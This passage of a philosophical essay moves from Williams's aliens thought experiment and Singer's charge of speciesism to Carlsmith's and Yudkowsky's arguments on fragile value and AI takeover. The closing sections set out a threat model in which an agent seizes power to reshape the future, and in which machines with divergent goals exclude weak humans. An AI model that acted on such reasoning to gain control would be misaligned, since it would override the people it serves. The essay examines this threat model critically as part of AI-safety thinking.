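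Harman allows for another source of protection, which is that people try to make their attitudes coherent. He sees something arbitrary in a plan to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals, and he thinks the pressure to be coherent has helped widen moral concern over time. But this pressure competes with habit and people's other desires, so he admits that the slave-owners might have no sufficient reason to change.

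The weaker side is safer if the stronger one cares about it. Suppose the stronger side in the dispute over the fields values each field its neighbours get at half a field of its own. Its fallback is then worth 7.2 fields to it, because it also values the land its neighbours might win in a fight. Nash's rule now gives it 6.4 fields and its neighbours 3.6. The stronger side gets as much land as it could expect from fighting, and the neighbours gain both of the fields that the fight would have ruined.

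### Loyalty to one's own kind

People might also want to resist a stronger side that cares about them. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams imagines benevolent and reasonable aliens who have run peaceful societies far more successfully than humans have. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they offer to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

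Some people would collaborate with the aliens, and others would organise a resistance under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty towards one's own kind, an ethical appeal that everyone already understands. They needn't claim that human beings matter to the universe. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. Human beings are more important *to us*, and the resisters can act on this without believing that the aliens have made any mistake.

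According to Williams, Singer thinks that special concern for human beings is a prejudice like racism. If someone gives "because he's white" as a reason for hiring a man, the obvious reply is to ask what that has to do with it. Singer asks the same about "because he's human". He thinks we should look instead at each individual's characteristics, such as self-awareness and the capacity to suffer.

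Williams replies that favoring human beings, if it is a prejudice, works differently from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom thought it enough to mention race. They made false claims about intelligence or character, which at least looked relevant to who should get a job or a vote. But when we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without needing to know anything else about them, such as how clever they are. Williams also asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant when being human isn't. If the answer is that we value self-awareness, he can say that we value human beings too.

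Williams adds that a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can answer him. Other animals can't ask for justifications or offer them, so the only possible question is how we should treat them. This difference is real, but it doesn't justify resisting the aliens, because they can answer back too. Williams agrees that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem.

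Williams admits that a difference in structure doesn't rule out that loyalty to human beings is a prejudice. A more consistent racist could copy Williams's argument by dropping the false claims about intelligence and simply saying that white people matter more to him. The man from Pisa has always argued like this. He will ask why he may not stand by people born near the tower if human beings may stand by their own kind without further reason.

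Williams could answer that "they're one of us" can be criticized. He says that any loyalty to a group is open to ethical argument, and that people are often right to distrust the lies and violence that go with such loyalties. The doctor can therefore object to what the man's loyalty does to people born elsewhere, but she objects out of her own concern for those people. Williams's argument shows that the lack of a cosmic justification doesn't count against loyalty to humanity or to Pisa.

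Williams also attacks the impartial view that Singer might replace these loyalties with. Some utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who is equally aware of all the suffering in the world. Williams thinks that if we took on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, we would find it unendurable and destroy the planet to end it. This conclusion seems hasty. A surgeon can want to relieve her patients' pain without feeling it, and an observer who was equally aware of everyone's happiness might want the planet to continue.

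Williams has a further argument that is harder to answer. Suppose the collaborators accept only principles that any rational being could share. The wise and fair-minded aliens might conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe would be better without us. Williams doesn't say they would be right, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But if the collaborators were reluctant, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

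Kantians would say that principles all rational beings could share would not allow the aliens to remove us. Even so, a person can fight for her life without first showing that her species deserves to survive. Williams quotes the German philosopher Max Stirner, who said that a man who strikes down an attacking tiger is defending himself, not his right.

### How many people one would have to oppose

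If a difference in goals is enough to justify opposing someone, the doctor may have many more opponents than just the man from Pisa. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem for people who fear that artificial intelligence will have values unlike ours. As Carlsmith presents the criticism in *An even deeper atheism*, our descendants will probably have values unlike ours too, so someone who wants to control the values of future machines for this reason should apparently want to control those of future people as well.

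Carlsmith takes the difficulty further. Yudkowsky has argued that value is "fragile", so that a future shaped by goals only slightly different from ours could contain almost nothing we care about. Carlsmith sets out where this could lead, in roughly these steps:

1. Some agent will gain enough power to reshape the whole future to fit its goals.
2. If an agent pursues its goals to that extreme, even a small difference between its goals and mine will make the result nearly worthless to me.
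3. Other people's final goals differ at least slightly from mine, and would still differ after careful reflection.
4. So almost anyone else who gained that power would ruin the future by my standards.

Rose-growing shows why someone might believe step 2. Two gardeners, one who cares mainly about colour and one who cares mainly about scent, may agree about almost every rose in an ordinary garden, because many roses have both. But a breeder who pursued only colour for centuries might produce roses with no scent. Carlsmith gives the example of two kinds of utilitarian who agree about most everyday questions. With unlimited power, those who want as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while those who want only to minimise suffering might leave it empty.

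The argument also applies to a person's own future self. Her values might change a little if she reads a book or falls in love, so by the same reasoning she should want to take control of the universe now, before her future self can ruin it. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he notes that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith uses it to show that people who think values are fragile must explain why the argument applies only where they want it to.

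They could reject step 3 by claiming that human beings would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. They could also reject step 2, since a gardener who prefers scent may still be glad to have a world full of colourful roses. Carlsmith thinks many people would make a far better future than a machine that wanted only paper clips. So someone can fear such a machine without fearing her grandchildren, as long as she fears it because its goals are so bad by her standards, and not merely because they differ from hers.

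The argument depends heavily on step 1. People with different goals already live together, partly because nobody has enough power to impose their goals on everyone else. Carlsmith therefore suggests that the danger has as much to do with the balance of power as with values. A reader of his essay disputes that every additional agent with different values makes us worse off. If that were true, he argues, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since each newcomer reduces their share of power. He doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, but accepts that newcomers could be dangerous if they were warlike or united against the rest.

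But a balance of power won't protect everyone. As the example of the fields showed, a side with no power gets nothing from a bargain. Carlsmith makes the same point about a world shared by many machines with different goals. They might make peace with one another and still have no reason to include humans, who would be too weak to bargain for a place. He concludes that good people need enough power to protect what they value, but don't need to rule everyone else.

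They may not want to, either. In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that parts of our own values favour pluralism, tolerance and helpfulness towards those whose values differ from ours. The doctor may think it good for people to be able to live by their own values. She may therefore want the man from Pisa to have his own money to spend on the people near the tower, but she can still stop him from closing her hospital.

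Carlsmith doesn't think this removes the worry about control. He discusses *The Abolition of Man*, in which the British writer C. S. Lewis imagines a generation with the power to decide what all later generations will value. Lewis thinks that if these people don't believe in objective values, they can only impose their own preferences, and so are tyrants over everyone who comes after them. He compares earlier teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new rulers to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

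Lewis's contrast is good, but it doesn't seem to depend on whether values are objective. A father who believes in objective values could drug his son into obedience. Another who doesn't could tell his son what he cares about and why, let him argue, and accept that he may turn out differently. The first father resembles the poultry-keeper because of how he treats his son. The second may have no answer if his son asks why he should value tolerance, but he hasn't tyrannised over him. If the son grows up to want everyone to think as he does, his father can still vote against him.
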